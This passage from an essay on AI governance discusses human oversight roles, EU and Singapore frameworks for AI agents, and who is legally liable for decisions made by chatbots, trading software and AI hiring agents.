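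Governments have adopted parts of this approach. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models must assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that the people given these responsibilities must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Assigning responsibilities makes it easier to find out who was responsible after a failure, but Green would also want evidence that those people can detect one.

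The 2026 framework for AI agents from Singapore's IMDA has no legal force. Wang compares it with policies from the EU, the United States, Japan and Canada, and finds that the framework places accountability firmly on the organisations that deploy agents. An organisation could follow all of IMDA's advice on approvals and still fail Green's test, which requires proof before the system goes into use that the oversight works.

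### The different jobs of a person in the loop

Most of Green's evidence concerns whether people correct an algorithm's errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list other reasons for including a person. A person can take over in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, treat the person affected with dignity, accept responsibility, slow a process down, or help users deal with the system. Some people are included simply to preserve a job. The scholars criticise lawmakers for requiring a human without specifying which of these purposes the human should serve.

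Their list shows that some jobs suit the governance layer better than others. No one can tell from a single rejection that a hiring agent prefers men, but the head of recruitment could find out by comparing rejection rates for men and women. She can also stop the agent and answer for its use. She cannot listen to an applicant explain a two-year career gap, because that takes someone with time for that applicant and the authority to change the decision.

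Human review can protect people's dignity even if it never makes decisions more accurate. Someone about to lose a benefit or go to prison may reasonably want a person to consider their circumstances and give them reasons. Green accepts that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context, but he would leave such decisions to people instead of asking them to check a machine. A clerk who spends 20 seconds confirming a rejection neither improves accuracy nor treats the applicant with dignity, so a law meant to protect dignity should require a conversation with someone who can change the outcome, not just a human signature.

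### Who is liable when nobody made the decision

Courts can hold an organisation liable without finding a person who made the decision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found the airline responsible for the information on its website, and ordered it to compensate the customer.

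The question is harder when the law depends on what someone knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on trades between computer programs on a cryptocurrency exchange. After a fault on the exchange, B2C2's software sold ether at about 250 times the market price. The exchange, Quoine, reversed the trades the next day and argued that they rested on a mistake B2C2 must have known about. Since no person had made the trades, the majority considered what B2C2's programmer knew or believed between writing the program and the trades. It found that the programmer had not known of any mistake, and Quoine lost.

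That approach suits a program that always gives the same output for the same input, because a court can infer something about what the program would do from what the programmer believed. The developer of a hiring agent built on a language model may never have had any belief about how it would treat a particular applicant. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have considered how a reasonable trader would have reacted on learning of the trades. His test works better for AI agents because it can apply to whoever governs the system, even if nobody foresaw the decision.

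People who suffer physical harm will soon have a clearer claim in the EU. A new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective product injures someone or damages their property, the manufacturer is liable even if it was not careless. But the directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as the income an applicant misses out on by not getting a job. The Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025.

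Employers and AI companies may also dispute which of them is responsible. Wang would give final authority over an action to the organisation that authorises it and bears the consequences, while letting AI companies restrict what their models can do. Wang works at a private company and recommends a particular system for recording agents' actions, but the principle is appealing because the employer knows the job and will face the angry applicant. But the employer may not understand the model or be able to correct it, and Gardhouse and colleagues find that AI companies do not have to disclose enough for others to oversee agents properly.

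The amended AI Act could widen this gap. Data Protection Report explains that an employer which builds a CV-sifting agent using another company's system becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the heavier duties. The original supplier must normally give the new provider documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Under the draft guidelines, a supplier cannot rely on that exclusion while promoting its product for hiring.

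A rejected applicant has other legal options. EU discrimination law can hold the employer liable for a rule that disadvantages women without justification, even if nobody intended that effect. From December 2027, employers using high-risk systems will also have to tell applicants that AI is involved in decisions about them, and many applicants will be able to demand an explanation. Until then, an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her may not think to ask for a human to review the decision.
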